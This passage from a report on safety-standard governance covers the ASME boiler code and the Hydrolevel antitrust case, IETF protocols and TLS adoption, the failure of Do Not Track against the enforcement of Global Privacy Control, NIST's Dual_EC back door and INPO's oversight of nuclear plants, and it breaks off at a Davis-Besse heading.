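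Even so, the number of explosions kept rising. Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade magazine, puts the rate at about one every four days when Hartford was founded. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the ten years after 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, and Hartford's own records show 365 explosions in 1897, or one a day. These raw counts don't show whether insured boilers were safer than uninsured ones, because industry had far more boilers by then and ran them at higher pressure, typically 80 psi in 1890 compared with 30 psi in 1850. They do show that boilers kept exploding under a system of private inspection that owners could decline to buy.

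### From Brockton to a national code

On 10 March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot up through three floors and the roof. Burning coals started fires, and gas from broken lines fed them. ASME's *Engineering History* gives the toll as 58 dead and 117 injured.

J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) records that C. E. Roberts, a manager at the insurer Hartford, found no carelessness in the handling of the boiler and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". An insurer had some interest in that conclusion, but hidden defects were a real problem, especially cracks in lap seams, where one riveted plate overlaps the next and covers the damage. Because inspectors cannot find such hidden flaws, the remedy is to build the boiler differently, which requires rules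 on design and materials.

Massachusetts passed a boiler safety law in 1907, despite manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". A five-man Board of Boiler Rules wrote the technical requirements, which at first filled three pages. Ohio later wrote its own law after another fatal explosion.

Separate state rules created a new problem for manufacturers that sold boilers in more than one state. Engineers estimate the pressure at which a boiler would burst, then divide it by a "factor of safety" to get the pressure at which it may work. Suppose a boiler would burst at 500 psi. A state that requires a factor of four will let it run at 125 psi, while a state that requires five will allow only 100. A manufacturer selling in both needs two designs, or one heavier design that costs too much in the first state. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, notes that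 safety factors varied by year, manufacturer and even model.

The manufacturers therefore had a strong reason to want a single rule. Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association, described in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (1903) how the association had lobbied federal steamboat inspectors for a uniform specification. In 1911, as president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society founded in 1880, he proposed that it write a national code. Invention & Technology reports that a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee and that manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies took part. ASME published the 1914 edition of its Boiler Code in 1915, in a single book of 114 small pages.

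### How the code works

Several bodies share the work under the code. ASME's committees, staffed mostly by volunteers from industry and government, write and revise the rules. ASME (2017) describes the committee behind its code as balanced between the interests concerned, and the committee publishes proposals for comment. The text is only advice until a legislature or regulator adopts it. By 1982, 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted it.

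A manufacturer that wants to build to the code obtains ASME's permission to use its mark and hires an inspection agency, very often an insurer. The agency's inspector has passed an examination and holds a commission from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of the chief state and provincial inspectors. The inspector checks the drawings and materials, watches the pressure test and signs a report. The manufacturer then stamps the boiler with the mark, so that a buyer or official anywhere can see it complies.

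Checks continue after installation. State law generally requires periodic inspection of the larger boilers, and the state accepts the work of an insurer's commissioned inspector or sends its own. An owner who fails can lose the certificate to operate. ASME has no power to shut a boiler down, so the state supplies the force, while the insurer supplies much of the labour. (Insurers later took on inspection in nuclear power as well.)

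Nearly everyone involved gained something. Manufacturers could sell one design across the country, and careful ones no longer had to compete with rivals who saved money by using thinner plate. Insurers got a common standard for deciding which boilers to cover. States got detailed rules without hiring engineers to write them, and people who worked near boilers got protection whether or not their employer bought insurance.

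Keeping the code current is a large job. It has grown from 114 pages to 28 books, and the insurance group Munich Re, which owns Hartford, counted at least 30 errata and notices after the July 2025 edition. Munich Re warns that no system automatically alerts users to them.

### How much credit the code deserves

Boiler explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, and Invention & Technology credits the code with a significant contribution to public safety. The evidence for this is weaker than for the 1852 Act, because the counts from before the code are not adjusted for the number of boilers in use. A better test would compare explosions per boiler between states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late.

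A simple before-and-after comparison doesn't work because too much else changed at the same time. Steel replaced wrought iron, and welded seams replaced riveted ones. Electrification probably mattered a great deal, because factories that had run their own steam engines switched to electric motors and bought power from central stations. Many small boilers near workers disappeared, and trained crews ran the large ones that remained.

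Some of these changes took effect through the code, which specified the materials and joints manufacturers could use. Boiler pressures also kept rising, which should have made explosions more common. The code probably saved lives, but it should not get credit for the whole decline.

### Hydrolevel: using the code against a competitor

Because so many states had adopted the code, a manufacturer whose product did not meet it could lose its market. The people who interpreted the code therefore had power over other people's businesses. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) shows how they could abuse that power.

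A low-water fuel cutoff stops the fuel when the water in a heating boiler runs low. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades with a float that sank as the water fell. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold a fixed probe. Boiling water surges, so the probe could briefly lose contact with the water even when there was plenty. Hydrolevel added a short time delay to avoid needless shutdowns. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer.

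John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler. Hartford's controlling shareholder, the conglomerate ITT, bought M&M within the year. *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a Texas A&M University teaching case for engineering students, describes a dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago where James, Hardin and M&M's sales chief, Eugene Mitchell, discussed the code.

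James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. The letter went out under Mitchell's name and did not mention Hydrolevel. ASME's staff secretary routinely forwarded it to Hardin, the subcommittee chairman, who then answered a question he had helped write. He treated his answer as an "unofficial communication", which meant he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. The secretary signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

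The answer stated that a cutoff must work immediately, and that with a delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This reasoning was faulty because, as the appeals court noted, if the probe was placed high enough, a cutoff with a brief delay could still stop the fuel before the water reached that level. But M&M's salesmen used ASME's letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

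Hydrolevel found out from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. By then James chaired the subcommittee. According to Texas A&M University, he stayed out of its discussion, but he helped draft the reply. The reply conceded that the code did not ban time delays, then added a warning about them that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary, and according to *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), published by the American Society of Civil Engineers, the clarification came too late to save the company.

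After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the affair in 1974, ASME investigated itself and decided that its officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the original letter, which came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued that year and later sold its assets for scrap value. M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000, but ASME went to trial and lost.

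### Why the Court held the society liable

ASME argued that it had gained nothing and that two disloyal volunteers had misused its name. The Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three. The majority relied on apparent authority, a rule that makes an organisation liable for the actions of people who appear to outsiders to be acting on its behalf, even if they are secretly serving someone else. Hardin's letter damaged Hydrolevel because readers took it as ASME's judgement.

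The U.S. Supreme Court majority also asked which rule would best prevent a repeat. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it could avoid liability by staying unaware of what its officials did. A rule that applied only when officials meant to benefit ASME would miss those who were helping their own employers, which was the more likely abuse. An M&M memo from 1973 had praised James for "influencing the various code making bodies to 'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The Court concluded that ASME was best able to supervise its committees.

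Justice Powell's dissent raised a serious practical concern that ASME might stop answering questions about the boiler code. It received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year, and one fraudulent answer had led to a judgment of about $7.5 million, far more than the companies that benefited had paid. The appeals court had already thrown out that sum as excessive, and ASME settled for $4.75 million after a retrial on damages.

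The decision does not make every strict safety rule an antitrust violation. The majority said the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with a reasonable basis in health or safety. But the decision still left standards bodies with a legal risk whenever competitors write rules together, and AI companies now want an antitrust waiver for a similar reason.

ASME continued to answer questions but began publishing its interpretations, which previously only the inquirer and the committee had seen. At least five people had to review each one, up from two, and anyone who thought an interpretation unfair could appeal. Staff and committee members had to sign conflict-of-interest pledges, and every committee had to review its own work every two years. Under ASME's current code, individuals may not issue interpretations.

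Publication and wider review are probably the most useful of these changes. James had formally stepped back from the 1972 discussion and still influenced the result, so a conflict-of-interest rule would not have been enough. Five reviewers would have had a fair chance of noticing that Hardin's second paragraph did not follow from his first. Publication would have let Hydrolevel read the letter when ASME issued it, instead of hearing about it months later from a customer it had lost.

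## Internet standards: success with compatibility, failure with privacy

Unlike the boiler code, which needed state law to bind every manufacturer, most internet standards have never needed a law. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, writes many of the protocols, or shared technical rules, that computers use to exchange data. It has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, yet firms around the world follow its protocols. But the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, spent more than seven years on a privacy standard called Do Not Track and then gave up because too few companies had adopted it.

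### Rough consensus and running code

Unlike most standards bodies, the IETF has no members and holds no votes. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, where the group is supposed to make its final decisions, and anyone can read the finished documents for free.

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how the Internet Engineering Task Force makes decisions. The engineer Dave Clark gave the usual summary of its approach in 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." "Running code" means that engineers trust a design more if it already works in real products.

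Suppose a working group seeking rough consensus has to choose between two data formats, A and B. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with A, people who merely prefer B will speak up. Resnick advises asking instead whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. The group then examines each objection. If it finds a serious fault, it changes the design. If it decides the fault is not worth fixing, it owes the objector a reasoned explanation, and the chair can then declare rough consensus. The objector can appeal.

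The number of supporters does not determine whether there is consensus. If 100 engineers support a new protocol and nobody answers the five who warn that it will clog the network, there is no consensus. Resnick also gives the reverse example, in which an engineer who has lost an argument persuades 100 people, some from his company's sales department, to write in on his side. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, the chair may go ahead with only five people in favour. In theory, a company cannot win by sending more people, as it sometimes can in a body that votes.

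At meetings, the chair may ask people to hum for each option instead of raising their hands. The chair uses the hums to decide where to start the discussion, and hums are harder to count than raised hands.

All of this depends heavily on the chair, who must know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one. Resnick admits that the IETF often falls short of these principles. Some chairs treat the loudest hum as the winner, and participants sometimes agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, so two flawed ideas go through instead of one.

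### Why nobody has to enforce TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the IETF protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, such as a password sent to a bank. When a browser contacts a site, it lists the versions of TLS it supports, and the site's server picks one. If they have no version in common, they cannot connect. A bank that invented its own version would lock out its customers and would soon return to the standard. TLS is a compatibility standard, like a shared railway gauge, and needs no outside body to enforce it.

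This mechanism can also keep an outdated version in use. The IETF published TLS 1.2 in 2008, but almost no connections used it until the second half of 2013, according to *TLS 1.3* (2022) by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Browsers and servers still shared older versions, so their connections worked and nobody had to upgrade. Researchers published attacks on the older encryption, but these had very little effect on what people used. This changed after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about government surveillance. Ristic (2016) notes that most browsers had added TLS 1.2 by the end of that year.

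TLS 1.3 spread much faster. About a tenth of the million most popular domains had enabled it by late 2017, before the IETF published the final text in August 2018. In 2024 HTTP Archive, which surveys the technology behind websites, found it on 73 percent of web pages loaded on desktop computers. Another 8 percent used QUIC, a newer protocol with similar protection, and 19 percent used TLS 1.2. In *Top 1 Million Analysis* (2026), the security researcher Scott Helme counted 576,464 popular sites on TLS 1.3 in June 2026, up from 378,162 four years earlier.

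Sites probably adopted TLS 1.3 more for its speed than for its security. It needs fewer messages to set up a connection, so pages load sooner. Helme told Venafi, a security company, that sites were moving to it because it was fast, and not necessarily because it was more secure. Many site owners also had little work to do. According to the IETF, all the major browsers support the protocol by default, and a few large cloud companies switched it on for the sites they serve.

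Browser makers also removed support for the oldest versions. A site that never upgrades will eventually stop working for most visitors, which is a stronger penalty than many regulators can impose. But only a few companies make popular browsers, and a standard without companies in a similar position to force upgrades might have taken much longer to spread.

### A signal that websites could ignore

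A news page often contains advertisements and hidden code from other companies. A company with code on thousands of sites can follow a reader from a newspaper to a medical site to a shop. Do Not Track was meant to let the reader object once, in the browser's settings, instead of on every site.

*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final version of the technical specification, defines the signal as a short line that the browser adds to each request for a page. "DNT: 1" means the user prefers not to be tracked, and "DNT: 0" means the user allows it. If the user has made no choice, the browser sends neither. The specification defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, such as unrelated websites, and then keeping, using or sharing it outside the context where the activity took place.

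Microsoft added the signal to Internet Explorer in March 2011, Apple added it to Safari in April, and Google added it to Chrome in November 2012, according to LWN, a technology news site. In September 2011 the W3C set up a working group to standardise the signal and agree on how websites should respond to it.

The group's members wanted very different things. Fielding worked for Adobe and Singer for Apple. Google and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supplied editors for a second document on compliance. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the online advertising industry, also took part. Some privacy groups found it hard to keep up with the conference calls, mailing lists and workshops. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, started a companion group so that they could still comment on drafts, according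 to W3C's *Do-Not-Track Community Group*.

Most people never change their settings, so a browser that sent the Do Not Track signal ("DNT: 1") by default would have asked sites not to track nearly all its users. The specification forbids this in an ordinary browser because the signal is meant to reflect a deliberate choice. That principle is reasonable, but it limited how many people would ever send the signal.

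The harder question was how much data a company could still collect about someone who had sent a Do Not Track signal. Every restriction threatened advertising income, and privacy groups saw little value in a signal that let tracking continue. In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance withdrew. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the W3C promised to carry on "with renewed momentum", although Peter Swire, who had just left as co-chair, doubted that it would succeed. Participants then answered a poll on whether to continue. According to Consumer Watchdog, Microsoft wanted to go on, while two of the group's chairs preferred to finish a Do Not Track tool before returning to the other questions.

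The group largely finished the signal that year, but left compliance optional. Fielding and Singer's specification gives a website a way to state which set of compliance rules it claims to follow, but does not require the site to change its behaviour when it receives "DNT: 1". Doty, West and colleagues (2019) wrote one such set, *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, to which a server "may claim adherence", and a company could ignore both documents without breaking any rule.

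Ignoring the signal also had no technical consequences. Suppose two newspapers receive it from the same reader. One stops sharing her data and earns less from each advertisement, while the other keeps sharing it. Both pages load normally, and she probably cannot tell which newspaper honored the signal. With TLS, by contrast, a site that breaks the rules fails to connect, so users notice.

By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). In its last phase, the working group explored whether sites could use its specification to manage the consent that European privacy law requires. But too few companies wanted it. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019, explaining that "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019).

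### The same idea with a law behind it

The Global Privacy Control (GPC) works much like Do Not Track. A browser or add-on sends a signal to every site the user visits, asking it not to sell or share the user's personal information. The main difference is that the California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to make this request, and the state's attorney general treats the signal as a valid way to make it. Websites no longer have to agree among themselves on what the signal requires, because the law defines it.

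The attorney general has taken action against companies for ignoring it. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2026), a law firm, Sephora had not told customers that it was selling their data, had not acted on GPC signals, and had not fixed the problems within the 30 days allowed. Sephora had shared data with other companies for analytics and advertising, which the attorney general counted as a sale.

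In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut began jointly investigating whether companies were complying with the signal, according to Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight* (2025). Early in 2026 Disney agreed to pay California $2.75 million. According to WilmerHale's *California Attorney General Announces Largest CCPA Settlement*, the complaint alleged that Disney had not treated GPC signals as valid requests. It also alleged that when customers opted out through Disney's web form, the company stopped using their data for its own advertising but kept sharing it with outside advertising firms. California's privacy penalties in the first quarter of 2026 totaled more than $4.22 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026), though not all of that concerned the signal.

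These cases show that somebody now checks whether sites comply, which nobody did for Do Not Track, but not how many sites do. Lowenstein Sandler counts seven settlements by the attorney general under the privacy law up to February 2026, which is very few compared with the number of companies that handle Californians' data, and $2.75 million is a small sum for Disney. A better measure would record the data flows from a large sample of websites before and after the signal is sent. Still, a firm that ignores GPC in California takes a legal risk that it didn't take by ignoring Do Not Track.

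### Who pays and who benefits

TLS spread without a law because the firms that adopted it gained something themselves. They kept their connections, and with version 1.3 they also got faster pages. Roberts and Ziosi's distinction between compatibility standards and standards that limit harm suggests roughly that TLS succeeded where Do Not Track failed because TLS makes computers work together while Do Not Track protects people. But TLS also protects people from anyone who might be reading their traffic.

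Whether a standard succeeds depends partly on who pays for it and who benefits. Members of a standards body will want to follow one that makes their own products work better, even if it also helps outsiders. Under Do Not Track, advertising companies would have given up income for the benefit of readers, who were not their customers. Any company that volunteered would have lost money to rivals that did not. Technical skill could not solve this problem, and a fair procedure could not either, because the companies that refused were free to leave.

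TLS 1.2 supports this view. Its main advantage over older versions was better security, and hardly anyone used it for about five years, even though the same organisation produced the much more successful TLS 1.3.

Outside pressure can change firms' incentives to adopt a standard. California penalized firms that ignored a privacy signal, and browser makers penalized those that kept an obsolete version of TLS. Both had power over the firms that were slow to act and were willing to use it.

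### A random-number standard with a suspected back door

Public authority helped the privacy signal, but it can do damage when government agencies help write a standard. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes cryptographic standards that federal agencies must follow and many companies adopt voluntarily. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which has extensive expertise in codes. The NSA also intercepts and decodes communications, so it can benefit from a weak standard if few others know about the weakness.

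Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from random-looking numbers. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. In the early 2000s NIST and the NSA worked together on standards for generating these numbers, first in an industry committee called X9 and then in a NIST publication. One of the methods the NSA contributed, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), relied on two fixed public values that the NSA also supplied.

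Researchers first warned in 2005 that whoever chose Dual_EC's two values could make its output predictable. In 2006, other researchers showed that the output was slightly biased, so the method failed a basic requirement for random-number generators. NIST published its standard that year with Dual_EC in it.

NIST and X9 responded to the first warning by adding a procedure for generating new values. But the standard still recommended the NSA's values, and manufacturers had to include them if they wanted NIST to validate their implementation of Dual_EC. NIST's testing programme therefore helped to spread the suspect values. Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, writes in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that nobody seems to have used the procedure for generating new ones.

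In 2007 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Wired* about the possible back door. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers needed to exploit it, and no plans to withdraw the method.

In September 2013, news reports based on Snowden's documents described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST reversed its position and advised the public to stop using Dual_EC. By then, more than 50 validated cryptographic products included it. Threatpost, a security news site, reports that RSA Security had made it the default in one of its software libraries. NIST was still removing Dual_EC from the standard in early 2015.

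### Why NIST kept it in

NIST asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and the board recruited seven experts. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes their individual assessments. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. He argued that NIST should have rejected the method even if it had been certain that the NSA was honest, because the possibility of a back door gave other people a good reason to distrust the standard.

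A NIST employee told the experts that the agency had asked whether it thought the method had a back door, when it should have asked whether to include a method that could have one.

Lack of expertise was part of the reason. Dual_EC used the mathematics of elliptic curves, and according to Felten, NIST had no specialist in them on its staff. Its employees were short of time and concentrated on the methods they understood. When the NSA said that the bias did not need fixing, NIST accepted this. Researchers later found that the obvious fix, discarding some of the biased output, would also have closed the possible back door.

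The committee's habits made things worse. Felten observes that standards committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that one determined member supports if it seems harmless. The Defense Department was already using Dual_EC as the NSA had designed it, which gave NIST another reason not to change it. Kelsey says the editors ignored or played down outside criticism. An IETF chair who followed Resnick's advice would have had to show that the group had properly answered both objections, however strongly the NSA supported the proposal.

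This case somewhat resembles Hydrolevel, in which an insider also used a standards body's reputation for a purpose hidden from outsiders. That insider wanted to protect his employer's sales, while the suspected motive here was national security. The NSA had a conflict of interest even though it was a public agency, because its duties were both to protect information and to intercept it.

Dual_EC may have done little harm to users. Another of the experts, the cryptographer Ron Rivest, thought that few people might have used it, but that it had considerably damaged NIST's credibility. Other countries and companies had adopted NIST's standards because they trusted them, and they now had to wonder whether they could trust the others.

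Excluding the NSA would have drawbacks too. Felten credits it with strengthening two earlier NIST standards, although it also persuaded NIST to shorten the key in one of them, which made that standard easier to break. The advisory board recommended that NIST continue to seek the NSA's advice, but hire enough experts to assess it and reject it when necessary. It also wanted academic and industry cryptographers to be more involved. Felten added that NIST should stop relying on text from private standards that outsiders have to buy, because this discourages the people most likely to find mistakes.

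NIST began to change its procedures. It had listed the NSA's co-authors on the random-number standard only in the acknowledgements. It promised to name such co-authors openly in future, publish comments on its drafts, and respond to each one in public. Kelsey thought these changes might help but were mostly not enough to prevent another Dual_EC. He had more confidence in changes to NIST's culture, a different relationship with the NSA, and cryptographers at NIST who could judge the NSA's proposals for themselves.

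## Nuclear power: an industry inspectorate beside a public regulator

Two organisations inspect every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a federal agency that licenses plants, writes binding rules, fines companies that break them and can order a reactor to shut down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the industry, which pays for it. INPO has no legal power, so its influence depends on how seriously the heads of electricity companies take its criticism.

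### Three Mile Island and the hostage problem

In March 1979, a fairly minor cooling fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. A presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that companies needed to do more than obey the NRC's rules. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The industry was already planning something similar. Its *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* proposed industry-wide benchmarks for running a plant well, and independent evaluations. INPO opened within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

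One company's accident hurt the whole nuclear industry. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a 2026 Live Science opinion piece that recommends INPO as a model for AI companies.

Every operator depends on the government's permission to run its reactors, and voters who are frightened by one plant are unlikely to feel relaxed about the next. A careful company could therefore lose a reactor worth billions because of a careless company several states away. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave this problem its name. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill also concluded that the nuclear industry had founded INPO out of self-interest, because an industry's reputation depends on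 its worst members.

This explains why careful companies want to police careless ones, but not why a careless company would listen when it could free-ride on the others. INPO therefore needed a way to pressure the people who run a bad plant.

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. In 1991 it evaluated each plant about once every 17 months. By 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 companies at 66 sites, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The evaluators include staff from other plants, who know from their own work what a well-run control room looks like.

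INPO evaluators watch people work and compare what they see with INPO's performance objectives, which are broader and more demanding than the NRC's rules. One objective in 1985 was that managers should monitor and assess what happened in the plant. At the Peach Bottom plant, evaluators found that managers were not involved enough in daily work and recommended that they observe operations and maintenance more often. INPO sets the objectives but lets each company decide how to meet them.

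The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating, with 5 the lowest. It does not publish the ratings or the reports, but the heads of the other companies hear about them. According to Claims Journal (2010), all chief executives must attend a meeting on the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants must explain to their peers what went wrong and what they will do about it. One executive told the magazine that when the head of INPO calls, "you call him back immediately."

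Embarrassment probably worked better in this industry than in most. There were only a few dozen companies, and their chief executives met several times a year. In INPO's first two decades, most of the companies sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so they could admit weaknesses to each other without risking the loss of customers.

Insurance adds some financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer sponsored by the utilities, covers damage to a plant and the cost of buying replacement electricity while it is closed. NEIL receives INPO's evaluation reports, and in at least one case it made receiving them a condition of insurance. It is less clear how much a bad report raises a company's premiums. GAO found in 1991 that the insurers covering injuries to the public did not receive the reports.

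An owner's interests also differ from the public's over what happens after a meltdown. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* argues that owners will pay to prevent a meltdown because it would destroy their plant. They have much less reason to pay for filters that would reduce the radiation released afterward, when the plant is already lost. The hostage argument implies that they have a little more reason to buy filters than this, because a large release would do more damage to the industry's reputation. But the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after the Fukushima accident in 2011, American owners spent many millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators and nothing on filters.

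The NRC has inspectors based at each plant. Since August 1990 it has required them to read INPO's evaluation reports, compare them with the NRC's own findings and check that the company has reported any significant safety problem. The inspectors may not keep copies or base regulatory action on the reports. The company therefore knows that a federal inspector will see a bad rating, although the rating does not lead directly to a penalty.

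### Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with a failing plant are usually confidential. Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, is an exception because the company sent the NRC a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate (Austin, 1988). The letter describes more than three years of warnings.

In December 1984 INPO found that the plant's performance was declining, and told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct their staff. It returned a year later, sooner than normal, and rated the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again because management was defensive. In April 1986 he met the company's top two executives about an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar mistakes had happened at other plants,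 but the company had not trained its operators to learn from them.

The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and criticised the staff's complacency. In November its chairman met the chief executive privately. INPO had just evaluated the plant again, found some improvement and raised its rating to a 4.

Philadelphia Electric had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told management about the operators' behaviour, and when that achieved nothing they told the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency heard on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. One week later it ordered the company to shut down the plant's only running reactor within 36 hours.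 According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the legal ground for the order was that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

The company then interviewed its staff, who described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

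INPO's role changed after the shutdown, because Philadelphia Electric now needed the NRC's permission to restart. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company blamed the operators, but INPO thought the real problem was at head office. In August 1987, INPO told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC but that the improvements were unlikely to last. The NRC also rejected the company's explanation. In September its chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard from Zech, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

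That month INPO rated the plant a 5 again. When its team presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its staff interviews. It gave way only after Pate argued that a safety organisation had an "inherent right" to the facts, where an NRC inspector could have relied on the law.

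In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. By the end of the month the company had accepted full responsibility in writing. It had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation and was searching for an outsider to lead it. The *Los Angeles Times* article "A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million" reported that the NRC later proposed a fine of that amount, then its largest, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, with conditions.

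INPO had correctly identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but a rating of 5, several letters and a private meeting did not fix it. The company made its biggest changes only when it could no longer run the plant. The NRC had also known about the problem and had been slow to use its power. It finally acted on information from the General Electric engineers, who took their complaint to the public regulator rather than INPO.

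### Did the plants get safer?

American nuclear plants have run far better since INPO began. In 1980 they produced a little under 60 percent of the electricity they could have generated at full power all year, a measure called the capacity factor. Since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90 percent. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one.

Capacity factor measures safety only indirectly, because a plant scores badly whether it keeps breaking down or closes for a careful inspection. Still, safer plants seem to have higher capacity factors. ISHN's *Safety pays in the nuclear industry* describes an analysis by Entergy, a nuclear plant owner, which found that from 1997 to 1999 the plants with the fewest NRC violations tended to run closer to full capacity and cost less to operate. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns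 are so rare that this proves little.

Rees treats the period as a surprising success for self-regulation. It is difficult to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO, because INPO covered the whole industry from its early years and researchers have no group of American plants without it to compare.

Public regulation became much tougher at the same time. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell describe how the NRC required better control rooms and more training in the year after Three Mile Island, and then inspected plants more closely. In the late 1980s this led to shutdowns lasting several years at plants the agency judged unsafe. There is some statistical evidence that public scrutiny helps. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that spent longer under review for their operating licences later had fewer reportable safety events. A 10 percent longer review was associated with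 about 4 percent fewer events a month. The finding held up in many checks, but regulators did not assign longer reviews at random, so the reactors may have differed in other ways.

Experience must have mattered too, since many reactors were fairly new in 1980 and their operators had a lot to learn. The effect of experience is hard to separate from INPO's influence, because one of INPO's jobs is to tell every plant about problems at other plants.

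A third explanation is the restructuring of electricity markets. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, while an independent producer lost income whenever its reactor stopped. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it to keep their reactors running.

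Hausman compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. If unsafe events fell from 10 to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, Hausman would attribute a fall of two events to the sale, because the other two would probably have disappeared anyway. The sold reactors improved more on measures such as fires and serious enforcement actions, although Hausman acknowledges that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare.

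Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the result for emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to these criticisms. Even if Hausman is right, restructuring cannot explain the improvement of the 1980s and early 1990s, because half of the sales were in 2001 or later. INPO also evaluated both groups of reactors throughout, so the comparison does not measure INPO's effect. INPO probably made plants safer, but nobody has shown by how much.

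### What both inspectorates missed at Davis-Besse

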